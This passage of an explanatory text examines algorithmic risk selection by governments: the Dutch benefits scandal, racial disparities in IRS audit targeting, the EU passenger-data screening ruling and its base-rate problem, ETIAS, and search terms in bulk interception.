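The office found no evidence of harsher treatment after selection by the model, and the table mostly supports this conclusion. Staff sent reminders to more of the people the model had picked, and the share of recognised victims is almost identical. The main sign of harsher treatment is that staff more often marked these people for future manual checks, although they rarely asked them for new evidence afterwards.

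This does not show that the model was harmless, because the same strict office also handled the comparison group. The law required staff to send a reminder before they stopped a benefit. In a sample of 100 childcare files where the model had selected the applicant and staff had stopped the benefit, 88 parents had not fully answered a request for evidence, and only 6 of those 88 got a reminder.

The sample also cannot show whether the model's cases ended badly more often, which is the most important question about selection. The researchers took equal numbers of files for each outcome, such as stopped, reduced or unchanged, so the sample does not reflect how common each outcome was. They did not judge whether the model was right to select anyone, or whether staff decided individual cases correctly.

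Even so, the study helps separate the causes. In the same sample, 23 of 500 rent applicants selected by the model were later recognised as victims, against 146 of 500 childcare applicants. The kind of benefit mattered much more than the method of selection. Most plausibly, the model helped determine whom the office checked, more often people on low incomes and without Dutch nationality, while the reclaiming rules largely determined how much damage that did. Amnesty International, the model's most prominent critic, does not attribute all the harm to it either.

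### Victims and compensation

In January 2021, the government announced that it would pay victims a fixed sum of €30,000, with more for those whose financial losses were higher. By June, according to Amnesty, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000. Amnesty objected that the scheme offered no effective redress for the discrimination itself.

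The model selected more than 80,000 different people. When Dienst Toeslagen published its analysis in January 2024, the compensation agency had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. The two counts differ in date and in what they measure, but they suggest that most victims of the scandal had not been selected by the model. Most people it selected are not recognised victims, partly because most had applied for rent benefit, which was not at the centre of the scandal.

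Parents can get compensation for how staff treated them after the model selected them, but as of December 2024 the government had not decided whether selection alone should entitle people to anything. Dienst Toeslagen said it was watching similar discussions about compensation at the tax administration and DUO, the student finance agency.

### Replacing the model

The office stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. In July 2020 its management permanently ended the model's use because the office had not properly carried out the privacy risk assessment that the GDPR required.

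Dienst Toeslagen did not give up on risk selection. It argues that it cannot check every application by hand and so must select some. In 2021 it planned a "treatment choice model" that would look for unusual applications and suggest a suitable response, such as personal help, a letter, the use of third-party information, a correction or a demand for repayment. This addresses one fault of the old system, in which a high score could lead only to a check, but it does not settle who gets selected.

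Amnesty called for much stricter limits, with bans on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them to score people in the search for fraud suspects, and on self-learning algorithms in government decisions that affect people's rights. The case for the second ban is mixed. Retraining reduced the weight of nationality in the Dutch model and eventually removed it. But the office kept no record of the training before March 2016, so it cannot show how the model treated people in those years. Requiring agencies to keep every version would deal with that problem and still let them correct a model that had learned something wrong.

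A ban on proxies would be harder to apply. Income, household type and distance to childcare are all somewhat related to whether an application is correct, and in the Netherlands also to nationality. An agency would have to decide how strongly a feature may correlate with nationality before dropping it. Measuring this requires nationality data, which people are reluctant to let the agency use because of the old model's history.

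By December 2024 the office was running a second pilot of a new model for rent benefit, "Indicatie Gericht Behandelen". The pilot was meant to test how well the model worked and to supply data for assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights, which the office had to finish before using the model routinely. The office promised to inform parliament before routine use began. It has also tightened the rules for marking people for extra checks and deleted all such marks more than a year old.

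## Choosing what the score looks for: tax audit selection in the United States

The Dutch benefits office trained its model on applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. An agency that ranks tax returns must also choose what to rank them by, because taxpayers can be wrong in several ways and by very different amounts. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could rank low-income taxpayers by how much they overclaimed in tax credits, or by how much tax they failed to report for any reason. Researchers with access to IRS records simulated both rankings, and they produced very different groups of people.

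Most of these audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. If the credit exceeds the tax someone owes, the IRS pays them the difference. The maximum credit for 2014 ranged from $496 for a taxpayer without children to $6,143 for one with three or more. To claim a child, a taxpayer must be a close relative, such as a parent, grandparent, aunt or sibling, and have lived with the child for more than half the year. The rules are complicated, and the government estimates that about a quarter of the money is paid improperly.

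*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces the high audit rate for the Earned Income Tax Credit to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. In recent years, 40% or more of the IRS's audits of individuals have been of returns that claim the credit. The IRS does nearly all of these audits by mail, and in about two-thirds of them it withholds the refund until the audit ends.

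### How the Dependent Database selects a return

The IRS found about three-quarters of the EITC returns it audited for 2014 through a program called the Dependent Database. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how it works:

1. A planning tool sets the number and type of audits for each month. It predicts results from past audits, within the limits of staff hours and the supply of suspicious returns. Staff can tell it to favour revenue, speed, a high reply rate or a low share of audits that end without a change. In recent years they have chosen revenue.
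2. The Dependent Database compares each return with outside records. The Federal Case Registry holds child support orders and custody details, and Kidlink, a Social Security Administration database, links children to their birth parents.
3. A set of rules flags returns that look wrong, for instance because two people claimed the same child or because the outside records contradict the return.
4. A scoring model estimates how likely an audit is to change each flagged return, and the system ranks the returns by score.
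5. The system takes returns from the top of the list until it has filled the month's plan.

No examiner looks at a return before this process selects it. The cut-off depends on staffing as well as on the claimant's file, as it does for the British councils that review Housing Benefit claims.

The outside records have gaps. Kidlink covers only parents, so it cannot confirm that a grandmother is entitled to claim a grandchild. In 2011 the IRS concluded that the Federal Case Registry was not reliable enough to justify withholding a refund without an audit. The IRS still uses the registry to choose whom to audit before paying, because officials consider it a strong indicator of risk. It is reasonable to require less evidence to open an audit than to decide one, but opening one of these audits freezes the refund.

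GAO also found that some risk scores differed by sex and dated from 2001. The scoring model that the IRS used from 2009 until 2024 contained 44 rules that predicted a change, each with a confidence value. It calculated a return's final score from the number of rules the return triggered and the total of their confidence values. This method was flawed because, under some conditions, a return could trigger all the same rules as another, and more, yet score lower. For example, if the score were a simple average, a return that triggered one rule with a confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9, while a return that also triggered a second rule with a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.7.

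### Estimating a gap that nobody records

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, and its selection programs do not use it. Elzayn and colleagues, a team that included IRS and Treasury staff, therefore had to estimate it to compare audit rates by race. They analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,627 audits that followed, excluding audits done for research.

For each return, the researchers calculated the probability that the main filer was Black from the person's first name, surname and census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 residents. For example, if 12% of the population is Black, the starting odds are 0.12 to 0.88, or 0.136. If the taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common, and residence in that block group four times as common, multiplying by 3, 2 and 4 gives odds of 3.27, a probability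 of about 77%. The method assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are independent of each other within each racial group, which is probably not quite true.

The researchers then estimated the gap in audit rates from these probabilities in two ways. The first counts everyone partly in both groups, so the taxpayer in the example adds 0.77 of a person to the Black group and 0.23 to the other. Because this mixes the groups, it understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability and compares its values at 0 and 1. It overstates the gap if a higher probability goes with more audits even among people of the same race, for example because Black Americans with more distinctively Black names tend to be poorer.

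To check whether both conditions held, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where voters had stated their race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. Under the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. The two estimates put the audit rate for Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for everyone else.

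This finding is fairly robust. The researchers got similar results for other tax years between 2010 and 2018, and when they estimated race from location alone. GAO judged the study reliable enough for its own purposes and reported that IRS researchers had confirmed the disparity. It also noted that the data on first names came from mortgage records, which is a weakness because rates of home ownership differ by race.

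Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. In the main calculation, this explains only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates, while 70% to 73% comes from differences between Black and other claimants. Other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap put that second share between 32% and 83%. By the lower estimate of the gap among claimants, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Among unmarried men who claimed dependents, the gap was more than four percentage points.

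### One group of returns, ranked by two targets

The researchers found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported similar amounts, so greater underreporting by Black claimants did not explain the gap.

To test other selection rules, the researchers needed returns whose errors they knew whether or not the Dependent Database would have chosen them. They used the returns claiming the EITC from a set of 71,878 that the IRS had audited at random for research. They ranked these returns in four ways and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for claimants. Two rankings used the true amounts of error, which an agency could not know in advance. The other two used predictions from models trained on much the same information as the IRS has.

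| What the ranking targets | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per audit | Audited returns with a wrongly claimed dependent | Audited returns with underreported business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 79.8% | 27.0% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 33.1% | 31.4% |
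| All underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 27.1% | 85.7% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 3.6% | 83.9% |

The two predicted rankings differ only in which quantity the model predicted. The simulation audited Black claimants 2.6 times as often as others when the model predicted overclaimed credits, and about a quarter as often when it predicted all underreported tax.

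IRS policy kept the researchers from publishing details of the real selection process. But public documents describe the Dependent Database as a program for finding people who do not qualify for credits, and the predicted-credits ranking produces audit rates close to the real ones of 3.00% and 1.04%. This is good evidence that the IRS's choice of target caused much of the disparity among claimants.

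### Why the targets reach different people

In a hypothetical case, a woman claims a nephew who spent too little of the year at her home, and receives $4,000 in credits she is not entitled to. A contractor hides $60,000 of his income, which brings him $3,000 in credits and saves him $12,000 in other taxes. Ranking the two by overclaimed credits puts the woman first, by $4,000 to $3,000, but ranking them by all underreported tax puts the contractor first, by $15,000 to $4,000. The law caps the credits but not the tax that someone can avoid by hiding income.

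These errors are more common among Black claimants. By the researchers' lower estimate, 26.6% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16.3% of other claimants. One likely reason is that marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, and the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child. However, Black claimants were less likely to be among the top 5% of those who underreported business income. About 0.4% of them were in this group, compared with 1.0% of other claimants.

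The choice of target explains only part of the gap. Ranking claimants by the exact amount of credit they overclaimed would have produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points, but the actual gap was 1.96. The researchers found some evidence that prediction errors account for part of the rest. Birth records were substantially more likely to lack the father's details when the child appeared on a Black taxpayer's return, so a father who correctly claimed his own child could appear in the system as unrelated to the child. Predictions also widened the gap in the other direction, because ranking by predicted total underreported tax selected even fewer Black claimants than ranking by the true amounts would have.

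### What a different target would cost

An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS an average of $369.70 in examiners' time, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. If the IRS selected audits to find all underreported tax instead of overclaimed credits, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, raising the average cost of an audit from about $33 to about $345.

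Elzayn and colleagues found that the pattern largely held when they allowed for these costs, and concluded that reducing the disparity need not conflict with efficient enforcement. Their conclusion is convincing if the IRS gets more money for audits. Based on the simulated averages, each audit would cost about $312 more and uncover about $4,200 more in unreported tax.

By the same averages, a fixed budget would uncover more if spent on the existing target. The money for 1,000 audits of credits would pay for only about 97 audits of the other kind. The 1,000 would uncover about $5.1 million in overclaimed credits, so each of the 97 would have to uncover about $53,000 to match them, more than five times the simulated average. The 97 would be the highest-ranked returns and so would yield more than the average, but probably not five times as much. The researchers expected the IRS to have to audit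 fewer EITC returns in the short term. They suggested that the IRS could reduce the cost by checking more business deductions by post, which the IRS said it would study.

The simulations leave out another advantage of the existing target, because they count the tax that auditors say is due without subtracting successful appeals or unpaid debts. When the IRS disallows a credit before paying the refund, it already has the money, whereas it has to collect from a contractor who hid income. However, an audit that costs the IRS little can be hard on a low-income family that waits months for its refund. Congress has not required the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underreporting, so the agency could give more weight to the burden on these families.

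### Counting silence as an error

GAO found a second fault in 2024, in how the IRS decides whether an audit was right. The IRS judges the Dependent Database mainly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the return as it was. Officials see a low rate as a sign of fairness, because it suggests that the IRS is leaving compliant taxpayers alone. But if a taxpayer does not answer the audit letter and the IRS withholds the refund, it records the audit as a change, just as it would if it had found an error.

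Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits that came from the Dependent Database closed because the taxpayer did not respond. The IRS counts an audit as a "default" if the taxpayer either did not respond or replied without enough evidence. In fiscal year 2023, about 60% of default audits were due to non-response.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 audits, 300 taxpayers did not reply. Of the 700 who did, 600 had made an error and 100 had not. The IRS would report a no-change rate of 10%, but the rate among those who replied is 14%. If 90 of the taxpayers who did not reply were entitled to their credits, 19% of the 1,000 returns were correct.

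The error can affect later selections, because the planning tool uses past audit results and the old scoring model learned its rules from them. If some kinds of taxpayers rarely answer letters, auditing them will look productive. The IRS's own research found that Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond. Low-income taxpayers may also miss letters because they move more often, or struggle to answer them because they have limited English or no bank statements to send. The Dutch office's model may have had the same problem with parents who did not send documents.

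IRS officials accepted that some of those who do not reply are probably eligible, but said earlier research did not suggest a large number. They also said they had estimated that errors were overstated by a similar amount for Black taxpayers and others. This estimate can be right even though response rates differ. If 40% of one group and 20% of another do not reply, the overstatement is the same when a tenth of the non-responders in the first group and a fifth in the second are eligible. But a similar overstatement for both groups would not make the no-change rate accurate or help the eligible people who lost their credits.

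GAO asked the IRS to calculate the no-change rate three ways: with all audits, without defaults, and without the defaults caused by non-response. GAO made six recommendations in all, including a check on the reliability of the outside databases, and the IRS agreed to all six.

### Selection models since 2024

In 2024 the IRS replaced the old scoring model with one that uses more modern machine learning. In a pilot, the new model picked largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate. But a high share of its audits ended in default, so some of the apparent improvement may come from finding people who do not answer letters. The IRS also measured how much revenue the pilot's audits brought in, which reflects the size of errors as well as their presence. This part of the agency still mainly audited credit claims, and EITC returns made up 78.1% of the refundable credit audits it planned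 for fiscal year 2023. The IRS has said it will reduce the number of postal audits focused on the EITC and some other credits. Elzayn and colleagues' estimates stop at tax year 2018, so they cannot show whether the new model has narrowed the racial gap.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in August 2022. Forty-three of these uses concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of the 43 were in operation. Most of the 43 give a risk score or recommend an audit or investigation, and an official then decides whether to go ahead. This is a stronger check than the Dependent Database has at the selection stage.

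One of the models began as a way to choose returns for research audits, and two other parts of the IRS now use it to choose audits by risk. The IRS listed all three uses as a single entry in its inventory because they had a similar goal. GAO was right to disagree. A research program needs returns that help the agency learn about taxpayers in general, while an enforcement program needs returns that are likely to be wrong, so a model that works well for one may not suit the other.

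The IRS also paid Palantir, a data-analysis company, $1.8 million in 2025 to work on a tool called the Selection and Analytic Platform (SNAP), according to documents obtained by the magazine WIRED. The documents describe the aim as finding the "highest-value" cases, Don't Mess With Taxes reports in *AI’s potential to increase IRS audits raises expectations and fears*. The IRS asked for selection methods for disaster relief claims, credits for home clean energy and gift tax returns, none of which is the EITC, according to WIRED's report as quoted in thewinepress's *IRS Contracts Palantir To Create Tool For 'Highest-Value' Audits, Tax Cheats, Investigations*. WIRED's report calls the tool a pilot, but an IRS privacy assessment describes SNAP as a working platform that had replaced an older fraud-detection system, so the pilot probably consists of the new selection methods. Palantir separately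 supplies the IRS's criminal investigators with software for analysing financial crime, which has cost more than $130 million since 2018, according to The Intercept (2026).

Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case* (2026) reports that, in a newer pilot, existing models will keep flagging unusual returns and an AI agent will then work on the possible fraud cases.

Outsiders could more easily judge these models if the IRS documented its tests. In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that four of the five AI uses it had examined had no testing documents (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). IRS managers said they had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the procedures. They have since agreed to do so, and to complete impact assessments for the high-impact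 systems in use.

Staff cuts may limit how the IRS uses and updates its models. The agency's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI in the first five months of 2025, about a tenth of its staff. One official told GAO that the IRS might not use a new model for ranking returns because it might have nobody left to audit them. Other officials warned that fewer audits would produce less training data, and that the IRS might then be unable to retrain its models when a new tax law changes how people behave.

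## Screening for rare targets: airline passenger data and the 2022 EU court ruling

Errors in American tax credit claims are common enough that even random audits would find plenty. But terrorists and serious criminals are a tiny fraction of airline passengers, which limits what even a very accurate selection system can achieve. The European Union's PNR Directive of 2016 nevertheless requires member states to screen everyone who flies between the EU and other countries. A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking, with the traveller's name, itinerary, contact details, payment and baggage. States may use these records only against terrorism and serious crime. In 2022 the EU's highest court upheld the directive but greatly narrowed what states may do under it.

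### From the booking to the border

Suppose a man buys a ticket to Brussels two days before the flight and pays in cash. The airline sends his record to Belgium's Passenger Information Unit 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed. Every member state has to set up such a unit. Airlines pass on only data they already collect for their own business, and nobody verifies the data first.

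The unit's software then assesses every passenger on the flight, whether or not there is reason to suspect them. One method compares the records with databases, such as lists of people the police are looking for, so it can find only people the authorities already know about. The other method is meant to find people they do not know about, and compares the records with "pre-determined criteria". The European Commission's example, which the legal scholar Janneke Gerards quotes in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), is a passenger on a route common in drug trafficking who bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash, a profile that the man flying to Brussels may fit.

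If the software flags a passenger, which EU texts call a "hit", a member of the unit's staff must review his record individually and decide whether the authorities need to act. If they do, the unit passes his record to a body such as the police, who might question him or search his bags when he lands. The authorities may not base a decision that significantly affects him on the software's result alone. The assessment also cannot take away an EU citizen's right to enter a member state.

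The unit also keeps the records of passengers whom the software does not flag. The directive set the retention period at five years, with names and other identifying details masked after six months.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose 100 million passengers fly in a year and the authorities would want to stop 1,000 of them. The software flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

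| | Sought | Not sought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 99,999 | 100,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

The hit rate is 900 out of 100,899, or 0.9%. More than 99 of every 100 flagged passengers are innocent, even though the software correctly clears 99.9% of innocent passengers. Assuming that a flagged person is probably guilty because the software is so accurate is called the base-rate fallacy. The base rate is the share of sought people in the pool, here 1 in 100,000.

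The general formula shows where the problem comes from. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of sought people whom the software catches and *w* the share of other people whom it wrongly flags, then:

hit rate = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching all 1,000 sought people instead of 900 would raise the hit rate only to 1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than nine innocent passengers in a million, instead of 1,000. At the benefits agency, where 5,000 of 100,000 claims are wrong, the same software would flag 4,500 wrong claims and 95 correct ones, a hit rate of 98%.

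A hit rate of 0.9% can still be a large improvement on chance. If officers checked 100,899 passengers at random, they would expect to find one wanted person, whereas checking the same number flagged by the software would find 900. Whether that justifies the system depends on how being flagged affects the other 99,999 passengers and on how much harm the 900 would have caused.

The real error rate was lower than in this example, but still high. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) cites a European Commission document according to which at least five out of six people flagged by automated processing in 2018 and 2019 were found on individual review to be wrong matches. Legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula note in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the member states'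 own statistics also contain high rates of false positives.

At most one flag in six, or 17%, was therefore correct. Several things could explain why this is so much higher than 0.9%. The figure combines database comparisons with criteria, and a comparison with a list of wanted people should produce fewer wrong flags than a profile of suspicious behaviour. The directive also covers many crimes besides terrorism, so the people it targets may be more common than 1 in 100,000. The one in six are people whom a reviewer did not rule out, which is weaker evidence than finding drugs in a suitcase, so the share of flagged passengers who had really done something may have been lower.

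Individual review can remove many of the wrong flags, but it has to be extremely accurate. If reviewers in the example cleared 95% of the innocent people and none of the guilty, they would still pass on about 5,000 innocent people with the 900 guilty ones, and only about 15% of the people the police stopped would be guilty. Wrong flags are easier to catch when they come from a database match, because reviewers can often compare a date of birth or passport number with the entry on the list. When a passenger merely fits a profile, the reviewer may have little to go on except that profile.

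### The Belgian case

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian non-profit, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court in July 2017 to annul the law that put the directive into effect. The law went further than the directive by also covering trains, buses and ferries. The Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice, which answered them on 21 June 2022 in Case C-817/19.

The Court of Justice called the screening "continuous, untargeted and systematic" and held that it seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection. The court reasoned that the many wrong flags might limit the system's usefulness but did not make it unsuitable for its aim, because automated processing had already helped to identify passengers who posed a risk. But it added that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on people properly checking the results.

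Thönnes and Vavoula object that the court did not say how many wrong flags would be too many or address the base-rate problem, although it had come up at the hearing. The objection is sound, because a state whose system is wrong about 95% of the people it flags cannot tell from the judgment whether this is acceptable. But a fixed limit would be hard to justify, since a wrong flag can lead to anything from a two-minute check at an officer's desk to a search at the airport.

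The court upheld the directive by interpreting it restrictively. Several of its limits reduce the pool or the number of possible reasons for a flag:

- States may screen all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise they must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports.
- The crimes must have at least an indirect link to air travel, and ordinary crime does not count.
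- The units may compare records only with databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have under alert. The court did not want them to search intelligence databases and build a detailed profile of someone who had merely booked a flight.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also shortened the time states may store passenger data. According to its press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states may not keep the data for more than six months unless there is objective evidence that the passenger poses a risk related to terrorism or serious crime.

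In *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, Thönnes (2022) argues that the court should have struck down the directive, which plainly allows five years of storage and puts no restrictions on flights within the EU. Thönnes had worked for a German organisation on a similar case against the directive. The objection is serious because an official who reads only the directive will find rules that the court no longer permits. But striking it down would have ended a system that the court considered useful, and the restrictive reading kept that system going with more protection for passengers.

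### What criteria and reviewers must do

The directive already prohibited criteria that used ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. The court held that the ban also covers indirect discrimination, so a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. This could affect the Commission's own example, because drug couriers may use the same route as families visiting relatives. A criterion that relied heavily on the route could then in practice select people by ethnic origin.

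Criteria must also target people who might reasonably fall under suspicion. The court suggested that authorities look for specific behaviour that experience has linked to crime, both in how people prepare for a journey and in how they make it. Authorities must count facts in a passenger's favour as well as facts against. For example, a cash payment and a late booking might look less suspicious if the passenger has flown the same route every month for years. States must regularly review their criteria and use what they learn to flag fewer people wrongly.

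The court required clear rules and objective standards for reviewers, so that staff in the same unit treat similar passengers alike. Reviewers must not pass a case on if they find no reasonable suspicion or think the result is discriminatory. The unit has to document each review, and the police must give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the software's. The court left it to states to write the standards. Thönnes could not find in the judgment what the standards should contain, and doubts that any standard could make up for so many wrong flags. His doubt is more justified for profiles than for lists of wanted people, where a reviewer can settle many cases by checking the passenger's identity.

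Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a passenger sues, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless state security is at risk. The judges in the SyRI case had no such access.

### Paragraph 194 and self-learning systems

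In paragraph 194, the court ruled out machine learning in self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. Its textual reason was that criteria the software changes by itself are not "pre-determined".

Paragraph 195 gives opacity as a further reason. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer has nothing to check and the passenger cannot show that the result was discriminatory. This could deprive the passenger of the right to an effective remedy in court. The argument came from the court's Advocate General, who gives an opinion before the judges decide. According to EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, he held that human review works only if the reviewer can understand what caused the match.

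In *The Future of the European Security Architecture*, Brouwer, Guild and colleagues (2023) describe a scene based on an American case. Three days before a flight, a traveller learns that the US has cancelled their travel authorisation because an algorithm found a security threat. The consular officer does not know what triggered the finding and can only guess that it was the traveller's contacts, past destinations or some pattern in them. To clear the traveller, she asks for 15 years of travel history and the details of everyone in their network, because she has no specific reason to check.

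### Is a frozen model lawful?

Developers can train a model on past cases, test it, and stop it from learning before anyone uses it on passengers. The Dutch benefits office's model worked much like this between rounds of retraining. Lawyers disagree about whether paragraph 194 of the ruling allows such a model.

The wording supports an argument for allowing a frozen model, which does not modify anything and whose criteria and weights are fixed before a passenger's record arrives. The directive also lets units analyse passenger data to create or update criteria, and having officials approve a pattern found by software looks like a version of this. Thönnes argues that the judgment does not, strictly speaking, ban self-learning algorithms in general, though some commentators had praised it for doing so. It excludes systems that change without human involvement or that are too opaque for an effective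 remedy. He thought in 2022 that this might cover most AI software then available, but warned that security agencies could avoid the exclusion by choosing a suitable system, such as one in which people intervene during training.

The case against allowing frozen models relies on paragraph 195 of the ruling. A neural network with fixed weights can be as opaque as one that keeps learning. Gerards calls the court's wording ambiguous and reads it as allowing machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. She adds that agencies might not want to freeze a model, because one that cannot learn from new cases soon becomes outdated. Letting it keep learning solves that problem, but people can easily lose their understanding of how it works.

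On the most convincing reading, a frozen model passes the test in paragraph 194 but must still pass the one in paragraph 195. A short scorecard could do so, because a reviewer can see which features caused the flag. A large neural network probably could not, unless it came with a reliable explanation for each flag. Even a readable model might break the rule that criteria must target people who could reasonably fall under suspicion. Gerards imagines an algorithm that links terrorism to late booking combined with frequent visits to the airport toilet. Even if the data contained such a correlation, it would be hard to treat it as a reason to suspect anyone.

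Such a model would be difficult to train anyway, because there are few examples of the people it is supposed to find. Gerards adds that the European Parliament's research service considers passenger data from airlines and from agreements with non-EU countries very unreliable. But she does not think leaving the criteria to officials solves the problem, because their experience can include stereotypes and nobody has shown that they would make fewer mistakes.

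### National laws after the ruling

According to Thönnes, all member states had chosen to extend screening to flights within the EU, so the limits on screening those flights affected them all. He predicted that most national laws would conflict with the judgment and that states would face long court battles. A German administrative court in Wiesbaden had already sent the Court of Justice questions about the German law.

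In May 2023, eleven months after the judgment, Thönnes and Vavoula wrote that most national laws still did not expressly require the authorities to tell passengers about a verified match, although the judgment seemed to demand it. Passengers who are not told can hardly use the right to go to court that the ruling strengthened. Changes in practice are harder to follow than changes in law, because outsiders do not normally see the criteria or the reviewers' decisions. Thorsten Wetzling, in the collection by Brouwer and colleagues, cautioned that in Germany independent review of data collection was often weaker in practice than on paper.

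### ETIAS: screening before the journey

The EU plans to screen visa-free travellers even earlier, through the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). People from 59 countries will have to apply online before a short visit to any of 30 European countries. According to *European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)*, a page by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), the system will check for security, illegal immigration and public health risks. Frontex, the EU's border agency, hosts the central unit, and each country has its own national unit.

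Software will process ETIAS applications and answer most of them within minutes, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*, while those that need a manual check will take longer. ETIAS resembles the Universal Credit advances in this respect. Unlike with passenger records, travellers will need an authorisation before they board, so a wrong flag could prevent the trip as well as delay them at the airport.

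The 2022 judgment interprets a different law, but Thönnes and Vavoula argue that its standards should guide the assessment of ETIAS, which also uses automated processing to predict threats. One purpose of ETIAS is to detect the risk of illegal immigration, whereas the court ruled that states may not use PNR data to improve border controls or combat illegal immigration. Illegal immigration is probably much more common than terrorism, so a larger share of the flags would be correct. If 1% of 100 million applicants intended to overstay, the software in the example would flag 900,000 of them and 99,000 others, a hit rate of 90%. But software is unlikely to predict overstaying that accurately from an application form.

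ETIAS was still not operating in late 2026. The EU had planned to start it in the last quarter of the year, but on 12 August Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. The EU gave no official reason, according to UNIAN's *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026). Reports in July blamed unfinished technical work and problems with the Entry/Exit System, a biometric register that has replaced passport stamps and caused long queues at some airports that summer.

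Czech and Polish embassy notices in October gave 2027 as the launch year, and on 10 November the Polish government adopted a bill to implement the system. The government expects a launch between April and June 2027, according to a report in the newspaper Rzeczpospolita cited by Narcity. Applying will be voluntary for at least the first six months, so the first results will come from travellers who chose to apply. These travellers may differ from those who have to apply later.

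## Search terms in bulk interception

An intelligence service that taps an internet cable starts with the traffic of millions of strangers. A computer compares the messages with a list of search terms, called selectors, and the service deletes most of the messages almost at once. Many selectors are email addresses or phone numbers, and whoever adds one to the list decides whose messages an analyst may later read.

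In bulk interception, an intelligence service copies traffic from a whole communications link without first suspecting the people who use it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' 2021 judgment in *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*, at least seven European countries officially did this, including Germany, France, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

### From the cable to the report

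GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, intercepts communications in bulk and narrows them in stages, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies. GCHQ first samples "bearers", or data channels, for a few seconds or minutes at a time to choose which to tap. It then selects some of the communications on those channels. Finally, it runs further searches on what it has collected, so that analysts see only the items it expects to be most valuable. About 100,000 bearers made up the core of the internet at the time, but the published report blacks out how many GCHQ tapped.

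Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had to explain its practice in court, so more of its figures are public. The table traces the traffic it intercepts from the communications link to the intelligence report, using figures the Federal Constitutional Court recorded in 2020.

| Step | What the BND did | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing links | Tapped networks that the Federal Chancellery had approved | 17 approvals in force; about 10% of the approved capacity tapped |
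| Discarding by type | Sorted the traffic and dropped irrelevant kinds of data | None |
| Removing German traffic | Deleted communications that seemed to involve Germans or people in Germany | IP addresses matched to a country with 98% certainty |
| Matching | Compared the content with search terms and deleted the rest | A six-figure number of search terms; about 270,000 communications kept a day |
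| Reading | Judged by hand which ones were relevant | About 260 a day passed on |

The 270,000 were emails, phone calls and chat messages between people. Analysts passed on about one in 1,000. Spending a minute on each of the 270,000 would have taken more than 500 people an eight-hour day, so the analysts probably did not open them all.

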